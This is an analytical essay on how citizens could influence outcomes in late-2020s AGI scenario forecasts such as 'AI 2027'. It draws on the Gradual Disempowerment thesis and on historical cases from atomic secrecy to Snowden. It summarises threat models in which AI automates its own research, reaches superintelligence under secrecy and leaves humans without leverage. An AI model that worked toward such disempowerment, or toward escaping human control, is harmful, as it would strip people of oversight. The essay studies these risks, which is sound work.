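# The Public's Role in Late-2020s AGI Scenario Forecasts

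## What scenario forecasts are and how citizens could matter in them

A scenario forecast is an account of how events could unfold, with dates, causes and quantities, that its writers present as plausible or likely. Governments and energy companies have long planned with scenarios. Since 2021 a few researchers have written them about advanced artificial intelligence, mostly placing the decisive events within a few years of writing. The best known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, which follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month. It then splits into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

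Ordinary people appear in these scenarios as workers who lose their jobs, protesters, voters and poll respondents. Whether their actions affect the outcome depends on what kind of claim the scenario makes and on how citizens can influence decisions.

### Stories, probabilities and advice

A probability estimate attaches a number to an event, such as a 10% chance that some system exists by the end of 2027, without describing how the event comes about. A scenario describes how, but each added detail can only make the whole story less probable. This also makes a scenario's date easy to misread. When *AI 2027* came out, its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year comes well before the median, the point at which half the probability has accumulated, if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many later years.

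It is fairer to judge a scenario by the causal links between its events than by its dates alone. If a scenario describes furious voters in October and an unmoved government in November, it implies that anger of that kind does not move that kind of government. Readers can check that claim against history even if every date in the scenario turns out wrong.

A scenario is also different from advice. *AI 2027* warns that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". Its writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, then returned to the branching point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. They say they do not endorse many of the choices in either branch. So a story in which the public achieves little is not evidence that its writers want a passive public.

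Some scenario writers do not aim to predict. For *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, listed 25 factors that could shape the path of AI and kept nine. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gave 512 combinations. CFG threw out those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories. It considered giving them likelihoods but decided against it.

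"Public backlash" was one of the 25 factors but not one of the nine. CFG defined it as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut AI progress down completely, a very high bar. It classed backlash as an "upstream" driver, meaning it makes a halt or a treaty more likely, and job loss as "downstream", meaning it results from how autonomous the systems become. Both choices are defensible if the aim is a short list of independent variables. But as a result, no two of the 512 combinations differ only in whether the public has turned against AI.

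### What the stories assume about AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence means a system much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. In these scenarios, AGI leads quickly to superintelligence because AI systems automate AI research, writing the code, running the experiments and eventually choosing the experiments that produce their successors.

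*AI 2027* measures how much AI speeds up AI research with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 10 in June 2027 and about 50 that September. In March 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and in the race ending it has superintelligence by December.

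The nine months are important for citizens because they fall between the congressional elections of November 2026 and the presidential election of November 2028, with no federal general election to interrupt them. But the same writers think the jump from AI that does most of a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses people at everything could plausibly run about five times slower or faster. If it ran five times slower, the nine months would become almost four years and include two federal elections. The apparent judgement that voters have little influence therefore depends largely on a judgement about the speed of AI research.

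### Five routes of influence

**Votes** work largely through anticipation, because an official who expects to lose office over a decision has a reason to decide otherwise. Hostile opinion alone does not create that expectation. Net approval, the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove, measures which side people take. Salience is how much the issue affects how they vote or act, which pollsters partly measure by asking people to name the country's most important problem. A company can have very low net approval while hardly anyone votes on the matter. Elections also follow a fixed calendar, which is why the nine months matter.

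**The legislature** can act between elections by passing a law, refusing funding, or issuing a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Refusing funding has the most effect on projects the state pays for. An AI company funded by investors and customers can lose a government contract and keep operating. A subpoena can reach private companies too, but someone in the legislature has to know enough to issue it. In *AI 2027*, Congress issues subpoenas after a newspaper breaks the story.

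**Protest and local refusal** make a decision riskier or harder to carry out. A march shows officials how many votes may be at stake, and it can bring disorder or embarrassment. Local refusal is more direct. A county that denies a data centre a permit stops the project there whatever the national government thinks, at least until the company finds another county.

**Being needed** is the least visible route. Governments and employers depend on people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so they have a reason to listen to them. The last route, **employees' refusals and leaks**, is open only to the few citizens who work inside the project.

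### What happens when institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument about the need for people. It asks why economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well. Part of the answer is explicit control, such as voting, boycotts and consumer choice. The other part is implicit, because these systems run on human labour and thought and falter if they neglect people badly enough. The paper suggests that the implicit part may matter more, and that it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen it absent.

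A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work benefits when they are healthy and educated. It also draws its police and soldiers from the population, so it cannot harm people too much without risking that these forces overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can refuse orders, and officials use their own judgement when they apply the law. If AI did most of the work, the government's revenue would come from AI profits. Surveillance and autonomous weapons would replace many of the police and soldiers, and software would replace the officials. Elections might continue, but the government could more easily ignore the results or roll back civil liberties. This could happen without anyone plotting it or any AI rebelling.

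Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everybody an income would not solve the problem, because citizens living on state payments would depend on the state and have lost their economic leverage over it. They also argue that the public may not notice and stop the process, because companies that profit from replacing workers will spend part of the profit on shaping policy and opinion.

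Nobody can observe a state that has no use for its people, so the argument relies on evidence from "rentier states", which get more of their revenue from oil or minerals than from taxing their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, develops this comparison. It argues that powerful actors care about people because people bring them a return through taxes or profits, and because people affect whether they keep their power, by voting or by making credible threats. Oil revenue removes much of the first reason.

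*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overstates the result when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The figures for Oman quoted in *The Intelligence Curse* do not fit that claim. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, just over $8,000 a year, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who made the comparison, attribute such differences to the threats that rulers perceive to their own survival. Norway, which was a working democracy before it found oil, has done better than either country.

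The cases suggest that a state with little economic need of its people may still heed them if it fears them or if the country already had strong institutions. That weakens any claim that the other routes must close once labour loses its value. Drago and Laine answer that few countries resemble Norway, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would make rulers less afraid of revolt. The token-tax paper concludes that legislators should tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, leaves much of the protection against disempowerment to politics, so it relies on votes still influencing the state after the need for labour has gone.

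Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this literature considers only feedback that makes matters worse and treats people as "relatively static onlookers". He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm labourers broke threshing machines. By his own account the direct effect of these revolts was often short-lived, so they show that people resist but not whether resistance works. The objection is stronger against the claim that people will lose their leverage gradually, because a slow loss would give them years to use what remains.

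The late-2020s scenarios pose a different problem. In *AI 2027*, most people still have jobs when the decisive choices arrive, and the government still needs their taxes, but the AI project does not need them. By June 2027, removing every human from OpenBrain's research would slow it by only half. The decision about superintelligence can depend on very few people even while the economy depends on millions of workers.

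Employees can influence an AI company by refusing to work only while it needs them, so their refusals matter less as research is automated. In AI 2027, OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some staff, including AI safety sympathisers, because it fears they might leak, and it loses little by doing so. A leak takes only one person, and it gives voters, legislators and protesters the information they need before they can act. Leaks also make it harder to judge how much "the public" matters, because a leaker is a citizen in a position that hardly any other citizen holds. If a leak changes the outcome of a scenario, whether everyone else's reaction also made a difference is a separate question.

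### When does an act change an outcome?

An act by the public changes an outcome if, with that act removed from the story, the next decision would have come out differently. Here is an invented scenario on which to try it:

> In March a company in Ohio finishes an AI that can do most of its own research, and 200,000 people march in Washington to demand that the company switch it off. The President, who has just learned that a Chinese laboratory is four months behind, orders the company to carry on under military guard. In June Congress sends every household 2,000 dollars.

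Without the march, the President would still have had his only stated reason for the order, the Chinese laboratory, so the march did not change that decision. Its effect on the cheques is harder to judge. The march changed Congress's decision if Congress paid because the marchers had frightened it, but perhaps not if it paid because of layoffs. The story gives no cause, so the question remains open. Even if the march did lead to the cheques, the marchers received money but no say over the machine.

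If the middle sentence were changed so that the President, whose party faces an election in November, lets the company continue only with outside inspectors, then without the march there would probably be no inspectors. That counts as a changed outcome even though the AI runs in both versions, whether the change matters a lot or a little.

Removing the public's action to see what changes is harder in two cases. In the first, the company's engineers walk out in the week of the march, and either event alone would have made the President act. Removing only the march changes nothing, which wrongly suggests that it didn't matter, so one has to remove both events and credit them jointly. In the second, officials act early because they expect a march. Since no march has happened, one has to ask whether they would have done the same if they had believed that people did not care. In *AI 2027*, the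 White House offers job training and unemployment insurance to placate a hostile public, so opinion changes that decision, but the race with China goes on.

The writer of a story decides why people act as they do, but anyone studying real events has to infer their reasons from minutes, memoirs and the order in which things happened, and can usually reach only a probable answer.

### Why compare AI with secret weapons

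Several scenarios place the decisive AI project under military secrecy, so it is fair to compare them with past secret weapons and surveillance programmes. In *AI 2027*, apart from Chinese spies, the only people who know the full abilities of one model, Agent-2, are a "silo" of the immediate team, company leaders and security staff, and a few dozen officials. Staff need security clearances, allied governments do not know what is happening, and the government justifies speed by pointing to a rival, much as in the Cold War. This secrecy affects every route by which citizens could influence the project, since people cannot vote on, defund or march against something they have not heard of.

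The comparison with hydrogen bombs is weak where AI is a product. The public didn't use hydrogen bombs or lose jobs to them. People use AI and work alongside it, so they can form a view without waiting for leaked information, and they can stop paying for it. Some will also defend it. Jedlička expects people whose livelihoods depend on the industry to form a bloc against those it has displaced, although some towns were also loyal to their weapons plants.

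Yet a company can sell one model while keeping another secret. OpenBrain has Agent-3 in March 2027 and sells a weaker version, Agent-3-mini, in July. At the story's pace of research, those four months contain more than a year of ordinary progress on algorithms. The public is reacting to a real product, and a tenth of Americans regard an AI as a close friend, but officials are already arguing about a different model. The weapons record is therefore a better guide to a project's decisions about what to build and whom to tell than to its decisions about what to sell.

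## 1942 to 1963: atomic secrecy, the hydrogen bomb and the test ban

### The Manhattan Project

The US Army took over American research on the atomic bomb in 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan Project. By February 1945 the project employed about 120,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Security officers kept the work secret through compartmentalisation, telling each worker only what the job required. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, officials split up the blueprints of the production plants before handing them out and required suppliers to make and assemble equipment in different places.

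In June 1943 Byron Price, who ran the Office of Censorship, asked editors not to mention atomic energy or "atom smashing", according to the Nuclear Museum. His request had no legal force, but most newspapers cooperated. In March 1944 John Raper, a Cleveland columnist back from a holiday in New Mexico, published an article that named the laboratory at Los Alamos and its director, Robert Oppenheimer. Raper passed on local guesses that Oppenheimer was making chemical weapons, or a beam to stop the engines of German planes. The censors stopped a follow-up in *Time*, according to *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013). General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

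Security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks from the wartime atomic bomb project, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). People in Santa Fe knew that the government was doing something scientific nearby, but not that it was building a bomb. Vice President Harry Truman did not know about the bomb either until he succeeded Roosevelt in April 1945.

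The Army needed money from Congress, so Congress could have found out about the project. Groves first drew on funds the War Department already had. When these ran short in 1944, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and senior colleagues briefed congressional leaders. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, counts seven of them and quotes Groves on what they arranged. The War Department would hide its requests under headings such as "Expediting Production". Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, would learn beforehand where the money was, and he and two colleagues would tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question it. The project received about $2.3 billion in total.

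Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter, looked through the floor debates on the 1944 spending bill, which contained $800 million for the bomb. She told Statecraft in *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that nobody had raised the item. The historian Barton Bernstein, whose criticism appears in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024), objects that she mostly rediscovered what scholars had long known, and made errors. But a wartime document supports her on how little Congress knew, and also shows that one congressman kept asking questions.

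In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Stimson's deputy Robert Patterson (1945) reported "growing restlessness" in Congress about the cost of the project and the refusal to explain it. Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee for military appropriations, had heard stories of waste and threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also proposed letting four discreet members of Congress see the plants. Engel eventually visited the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee. Truman had also asked questions while he was a senator investigating war contracts, but dropped them at Stimson's request.

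Pry argues that historians underrate Congress, since the bomb would have been impossible without its help. He is right that the project needed congressional money, but the help came from seven members, whose main contribution was to keep more than 500 others from asking questions. Engel's persistence made officials willing to show him more, but it had no effect on what they were building.

Patterson complained of trouble recruiting workers for the project, so they could bargain over wages or leave, but they had no say over the bomb. The physicist Edward Condon, who did know about the bomb, left Los Alamos after a month because he found compartmentalisation intolerable, and the work went on without him. Americans might well have approved of the bomb had they known, since the country was at war and its leaders feared that Germany would build one first, but secrecy made it impossible to find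 out. Secrecy also failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, whose spies at Los Alamos were sending home details of it while most American legislators did not know it existed.

### The scientists' campaign for civilian control

The public learned of the atomic bomb on 6 August 1945, when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima. Six days later the government released the Smyth Report, an unclassified account of the project, and in October a House committee held hearings on who should control the technology in peacetime.

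The Truman administration backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have given control of atomic energy to a commission of officers and civilians. People who broke its secrecy rules would have faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to the American Physical Society. Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, found the bill acceptable. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge did not, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records. In November they and others formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office in Washington and one secretary. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau, a veterans' organisation and the trade unions of the Congress of Industrial Organizations among the groups that joined them.

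Scientists flooded the House committee with protests, and it began to rewrite the bill. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act, which moved the bomb programme from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

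Unlike most citizens, the campaigners understood the subject better than the legislators did, and the government needed them to keep its laboratories open. This gave them leverage without having to march. Truman acknowledged the government's dependence on them when he asked Congress to act quickly, warning that many of the people who ran the plants were preparing to go back to their ordinary work.

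It is harder to tell how much the campaign affected the outcome. In *Our History* the Federation describes itself as "instrumental" in passing the Act, though it has an interest in saying so. Pry hardly mentions the scientists' lobbying and explains the new bill by Congress's concern for its own powers. At the House hearings Representative Charles Clason got Groves to agree that the original bill would leave Congress "out of the picture" except on spending. Others feared that the administration would hand atomic secrets to the United Nations. These objections would probably have forced a rewrite without the scientists' campaign, but they do not explain why the rewrite took the programme away from the Army. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, opposition to Army control came above all from the scientists' movement, so civilian control is the part of the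 Act for which the campaign can most plausibly take credit.

The campaigners lost on international control of atomic energy, a goal of the Federation that they cared about at least as much. The Act forbade sharing weapon designs with other countries. Congress also added a Military Liaison Committee to advise the new commission, and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, to oversee it. The United States went on making bombs under civilian control. These civilians, their scientific advisers and the legislators on the Joint Committee argued over the next weapon, mostly in secret.

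### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which gets its energy from fusing light atoms. He envisaged one 800 times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman apparently first heard of the idea early in October. McMahon, who now chaired the Joint Committee, began pressing him for a crash programme.

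The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. They argued that a bomb able to destroy a major city had no real military value and that pursuing it would start a catastrophic arms race. Two of the advisers, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, added that it would be "in practical effect" almost a weapon of genocide, as quoted by the Nuclear Museum. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, replied that the scientists had gone beyond their jurisdiction. They argued that the Soviets would build the weapon regardless, so the United States should build it first.

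Truman referred the question to a special committee made up of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Atomic Energy Commission chairman David Lilienthal. Lilienthal had serious doubts, but on 31 January 1950 the committee recommended going ahead, and Truman agreed the same day. By Lilienthal's account the meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it and, when told they could, said he had no choice.

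By then, newspaper readers knew something about the hydrogen bomb. Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado had let word of it slip on television in November, and a long press article about it had appeared on 18 January. But the advisers' report was secret, so the public did not know that the government's experts had called the bomb a mistake, or why. Anyone polled in those weeks would have judged the bomb without knowing the main argument against it.

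Truman announced his decision the day he made it, but the public learned little about its extent. He said he had directed the commission to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The New York Review of Books describes the announcement as being in the lowest possible key, and adds that in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort. In his letter to Lilienthal, preserved in Nonpro Archive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), Truman left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Defense Department and asked officials to disclose nothing further. *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, a later Defense Department memorandum by Foster, cites another instruction in that letter, to develop the means of delivering the bomb at the same time.

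This is the closest precedent for the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, the joint body of officials and company leaders that controls OpenBrain's AIs. It differs in that the three men advised an elected president, who could have overruled them, and none of them owned a company that stood to profit.

Citizens had no effective way to oppose the hydrogen bomb. Congress should have given them one, but through McMahon it was pushing for the bomb. Public feeling may still have influenced Truman, though in the opposite direction from the one the advisers wanted. Lilienthal wrote in his journal that Truman said Senator Johnson's remark had caused so much talk and excitement that he felt he had no alternative but to go ahead. If Truman meant this, the leak and the public reaction to it narrowed his choice. But his question about the Russians suggests that he would have made the same decision without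 the publicity, and *History Today* also concludes that he had little real doubt.

### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose 23 crew members all fell ill. The radio operator died that September. The government could keep the bomb's design secret, but it could not hide the fallout once the sick crew had returned to Japan.

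From then on people could learn about the tests from their effects. In St Louis, volunteers began collecting children's baby teeth in 1958 so that scientists could measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions that the body stores in bones and teeth as it does calcium. This gave parents evidence about their own children that did not depend on what officials chose to release.

Campaign groups grew quickly. Americans founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament followed in Britain a year later. At their height, the British marches to or from the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. The article also reports that polls of the time showed overwhelming distaste for nuclear war and support for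 abolishing nuclear weapons. These polls are weak evidence of how much the issue mattered to voters, because someone who wants all nuclear weapons gone may still vote on taxes.

In late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated a test ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks, at first underground. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that both the moratorium and the 1963 treaty came about "in large part" because of the protests.

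The United States resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962, though protest may have helped to delay it by some months. Wittner (2017) quotes Adrian Fisher, an American arms control official, who remembered pickets outside the White House and concluded "that's the reason we didn't resume atmospheric testing". A delay would still count as a changed outcome, but a much smaller one than Fisher suggested.

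Better evidence comes from Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, he later credited campaigners, including Women Strike for Peace, rather than the government's own arms controllers, with persuading Kennedy to support a test ban. Wiesner was close to the President and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the campaigners' influence at his colleagues' expense. Still, his recollection cannot show what Kennedy would have done without the campaigners.

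Two other causes contributed to the test ban. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and Wittner, in *Looking Back*, accepts that it gave the test ban new impetus. He also stresses the part of Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-founder of SANE, who carried messages between Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. Cousins eased Khrushchev's suspicions and then, as Wittner relates in OpEdNews (2023), persuaded Kennedy to give a conciliatory speech, part of which Cousins wrote himself. Cousins was a private citizen with access to both leaders, so his success is weak evidence of what a marcher at Aldermaston could achieve, though the movement may have helped to give him his standing.

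The other cause was verification. American aircraft and instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside Soviet territory. Small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors on the ground. By early 1963 they were asking for seven inspections a year, and Khrushchev was offering two or three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed that August, avoided this dispute by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

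The tests that the treaty banned were both the ones that frightened parents and the ones that each side could check without inspectors, so either protest or verification could explain where the boundary fell. Wittner's *The Power of Protest* goes further and attributes nuclear restraint in general to the disarmament movement, a claim that the treaty alone cannot support. The evidence better fits a more modest reading, in which nine years of alarm about fallout made atmospheric testing politically damaging and kept a ban on the agenda, the missile crisis made both leaders want an agreement, and verification determined how much they could agree on. Without the movement there might have been no draft ready to sign in 1963. The public also had two presidential elections during those nine years, but there are none in the nine decisive months of *AI 2027*.

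Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate and feared he would not get it. His allies spent August and September rallying support, and Common Dreams (2013) credits organisers with shifting public opinion and, through it, the Senate. The claim that four in five Americans opposed the treaty in August and four in five backed it a month later is hard to believe. Letters to Congress did run heavily against it, and somebody may have mistaken them for a poll. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, so 15 senators would have had to switch sides to defeat it. With a margin that wide, either the campaign was very effective or the treaty was safer than Kennedy thought.

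Underground testing continued, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. Wittner acknowledges that popular pressure to end testing faded once people stopped worrying about fallout. Some activists were exhausted, others believed the danger had passed, and many turned to opposing the war in Vietnam.

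## 1969 to 2018: missile defence, the nuclear freeze, surveillance and Project Maven

### Sentinel and Safeguard

In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, announced Sentinel, a network of nuclear-armed missiles to shoot down incoming ones. He presented it as a thin shield against China, which did not yet have missiles that could reach America, and ruled out defending cities against the Soviet Union as unworkable. Sentinel's main interceptor had a range of about 400 miles, so its bases could have been far from any city. Yet eight of the first ten candidate areas the Army named that November were near cities, including Boston, Chicago and Seattle. *Stopping Sentinel*, a study written a few years later, finds only one reason for building there, which was to allow later expansion into the larger system McNamara had rejected.

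Seattle was the first city to object to the Army's Sentinel missile defence system, because the Army wanted an old fort that the city had planned to turn into a park. In Chicago, physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory read about the plan in a local newspaper, studied it for two weeks and took the story to the press. At a meeting in Westchester, a western suburb, all but about 25 of nearly 400 people opposed the site in a show of hands. The Army then chose Libertyville, a more conservative town whose mayor preferred to trust the experts. The physicists went there too, with leaflets mapping the sixty square miles that an exploding warhead would flatten. Most of the scientists who opposed Sentinel thought the arms race was far more dangerous than an accident, but the public came to the meetings because they feared an accident.

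In January 1969 more than 2,000 people came to an Army briefing in Reading, outside Boston. A former Army official who attended wrote the next morning that if other towns reacted the same way, Congress might well have to cancel the missile defence system. In February Melvin Laird, the new Secretary of Defense, halted the work, which The Harvard Crimson attributed to protests by residents and members of Congress. On 14 March President Nixon moved the bases away from the cities, made protecting American missile silos their main task, and renamed the system Safeguard.

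A new administration was reviewing its weapons anyway, and Laird told Congress that Sentinel had looked provocative to the Soviet Union. But critics had made that argument since 1967 without getting any base moved. Daniel Fink, one of the Pentagon officials who chose the sites, later admitted that he would have put them further out if he had foreseen "the outcry of the cities". The residents therefore probably changed where the missiles went. They had less effect on the system's purpose, since the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, judges that Safeguard kept essentially the same missions as Sentinel.

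The dispute also shifted votes in the Senate. In October 1968 an attempt to bar money for Sentinel lost 25–45, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. On 6 August 1969 an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican from Maine, to stop Safeguard tied at 50–50, and a tied amendment fails. Vice President Spiro Agnew's vote, often credited with saving the system, only made the result 50–51, according to Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style*. A second amendment that day, which would have allowed research but not deployment, lost 49–51.

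Most Americans took little notice. In polls collected in *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense* (Graham, 1986), 23% favoured Nixon's plan in April 1969, 18% opposed it, and 59% had not heard of it or had no opinion. By July the figures were 18%, 10% and 72%. Supporters outnumbered opponents in the months when the Senate came within one vote of ending the programme, so the senators who voted to end it cannot have been following a national majority. They were hearing from a minority that cared a great deal. Charles Percy of Illinois received 750 to 1,000 letters a week about it, nearly all hostile. Graham finds that people with more than a college education turned against the system during 1969, but the wider public did so only in January 1971, when 40% wanted to cut spending on it and 15% to increase it.

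By then Congress had become reluctant to pay for more bases. An attempt to cut funding for additional sites failed 47–52 in August 1970, but the Senate Armed Services Committee had already refused four of them. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to two sites and 200 interceptors each. Laird testified that he had accepted the limit because he no longer expected Congress to authorise the full system. The Army completed one base, in North Dakota, and soon closed it. In a 1974 survey of the area, described in the Historic American Engineering Record's *Safeguard*, four in five respondents said the project had been good for local business and jobs.

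### The nuclear freeze and Star Wars

The freeze campaign had the national majorities that Sentinel's opponents lacked. In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, a disarmament researcher, and several peace groups published a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York. That autumn about a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze, which was on the ballot in ten states and dozens of cities and counties. Voters approved it in nine of the ten states. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that five polls in 1983 found on average 72% in favour and 20% against.

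Congress gave these majorities much less than they had asked for. The day before the New York march, the Christian Science Monitor reported that a Senate committee had rejected a freeze proposal (*Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal*, 1982). In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with a weaker text. After the November elections strengthened the Democrats, the House passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 to 149 on 4 May 1983. Reagan's supporters had inserted a clause that would cancel any freeze not followed in time by the arms cuts he favoured, as NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported. Reagan still said the day after the vote that he could not "responsibly support" the resolution (Reagan Library, 1983). The Senate shelved the freeze by 58 to 40 that October.

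For a time, the movement had more effect on funding. In December 1982 Congress held up funds for the MX, a new long-range missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the campaign with the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history. But the House released MX money in the same month that it voted for the freeze.

In March 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on weapons that would destroy missiles in flight, some of them from space. Critics called it Star Wars. Two polls that April gave opposite results. In one, 58% opposed and 36% favoured spending billions of dollars on lasers and particle beams in space. In the other, 54% favoured and 37% opposed developing such "defensive weapons". Graham concludes that people supported the idea when pollsters stressed defence and rejected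 it when they mentioned cost or nuclear weapons. The proposal let Reagan respond to voters who feared nuclear war without accepting a nuclear freeze.

In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform. Their candidate, Walter Mondale, received about 41% of the vote, and Reagan won 49 states. If voters' views roughly matched the polls, about three in ten voters favoured the freeze but voted against the candidate who promised it.

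Wittner argues that the movement succeeded all the same. In April 1982, a month after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his Secretary of State, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. This is the best evidence that the campaign influenced him, because he said it in private and tied it to political pressure. But he also had a personal horror of nuclear war, and there was no treaty until a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted one. In 1987 the two governments agreed to abolish medium-range missiles. Gorbachev credited the peace movements with shaping his thinking, though he said so to an American newspaper while he was courting Western opinion. The evidence that the campaign changed Reagan's language is stronger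 than the evidence that it led to the treaties.

### Total Information Awareness

In January 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, opened an office under John Poindexter, a former national security adviser, to develop a system called Total Information Awareness. It was meant to search bank, travel, medical and communications records for signs of terrorist plans. Poindexter called it a "Manhattan Project" for counter-terrorism, but it was not secret. Press reports made it notorious in November 2002, and civil liberties groups on the left and the right attacked it together.

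Early in 2003 Congress accepted an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden that demanded a full report and restricted the system's use on Americans. In May the Pentagon renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. In July senators publicised another of the office's projects, an online market in which traders could have bet on political violence in the Middle East. The Pentagon cancelled it within a day or so, and Poindexter resigned. In September, about ten months after the first outcry, Congress closed the office and cut off its funding.

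The same law allowed intelligence agencies to keep some of the tools for use against foreign targets, with the details set out in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the main components had moved to a research group housed at the National Security Agency (NSA) under the names Basketball and Topsail. The Pentagon would probably have kept the office without the outcry, but the public and Congress had no way to follow the work once its budget was classified.

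Congress was also debating a less important programme than Stellar Wind. Under Stellar Wind, which President Bush had secretly authorised, the NSA had been collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk since the autumn of 2001.

### The Snowden disclosures

Newspapers uncovered parts of this surveillance in 2005 and 2006, first the wiretapping without warrants and then a vast database of calls. Congress responded in 2008 with a law that authorised much of the surveillance. By then a secret court had begun approving the bulk collection of call records under section 215 of the Patriot Act, the anti-terrorism law of 2001.

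Members of the intelligence committees knew this but could not say so publicly. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir". Wyden knew the answer was false, but secrecy rules prevented him from correcting it. Unlike the seven congressional leaders who willingly helped to hide the atomic bomb in 1944, Wyden opposed the programme but could not publicly explain why.

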